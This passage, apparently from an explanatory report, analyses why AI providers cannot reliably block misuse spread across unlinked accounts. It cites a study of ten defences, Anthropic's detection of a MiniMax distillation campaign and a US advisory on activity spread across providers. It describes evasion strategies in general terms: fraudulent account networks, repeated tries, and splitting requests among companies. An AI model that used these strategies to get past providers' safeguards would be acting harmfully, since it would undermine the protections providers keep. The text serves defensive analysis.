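The provider can still block requests, but it will also block some from honest users. Suppose the person needs one particular answer, and ten honest users send requests that can't be told apart from the person's. To be sure of stopping the person, the provider must refuse all eleven requests. If it refuses each request with probability one half, it stops the person half the time and wrongly blocks five honest requests on average.

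Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 programming tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every defence either failed to stop the misuse or exceeded these limits. The result depends on the misuser having accounts that the provider can't connect. Account age is useful evidence if honest users have long-standing accounts and the misuser has new ones, but Sun and colleagues found that it stopped being enough when the misuser could keep trying.

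Large operations often leave traces, though someone who needs only a few answers would leave far fewer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the company detected a distillation campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, while it was still under way. Such campaigns use networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, a coordinated change that can show up in logs.

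The answers may also come from several companies. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn in a joint advisory that Chinese AI companies' distillation operations spread their activity across providers to avoid detection at any single point. Each provider then has a record of only part of the activity.

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for each new identity or control over how people use the answers. The identity checks for Mythos and Daybreak provide some of this, but only for people who apply to those programmes. Companies could connect more of the activity by sharing warnings about suspicious accounts, but they would still have no record of models that people run on private computers.
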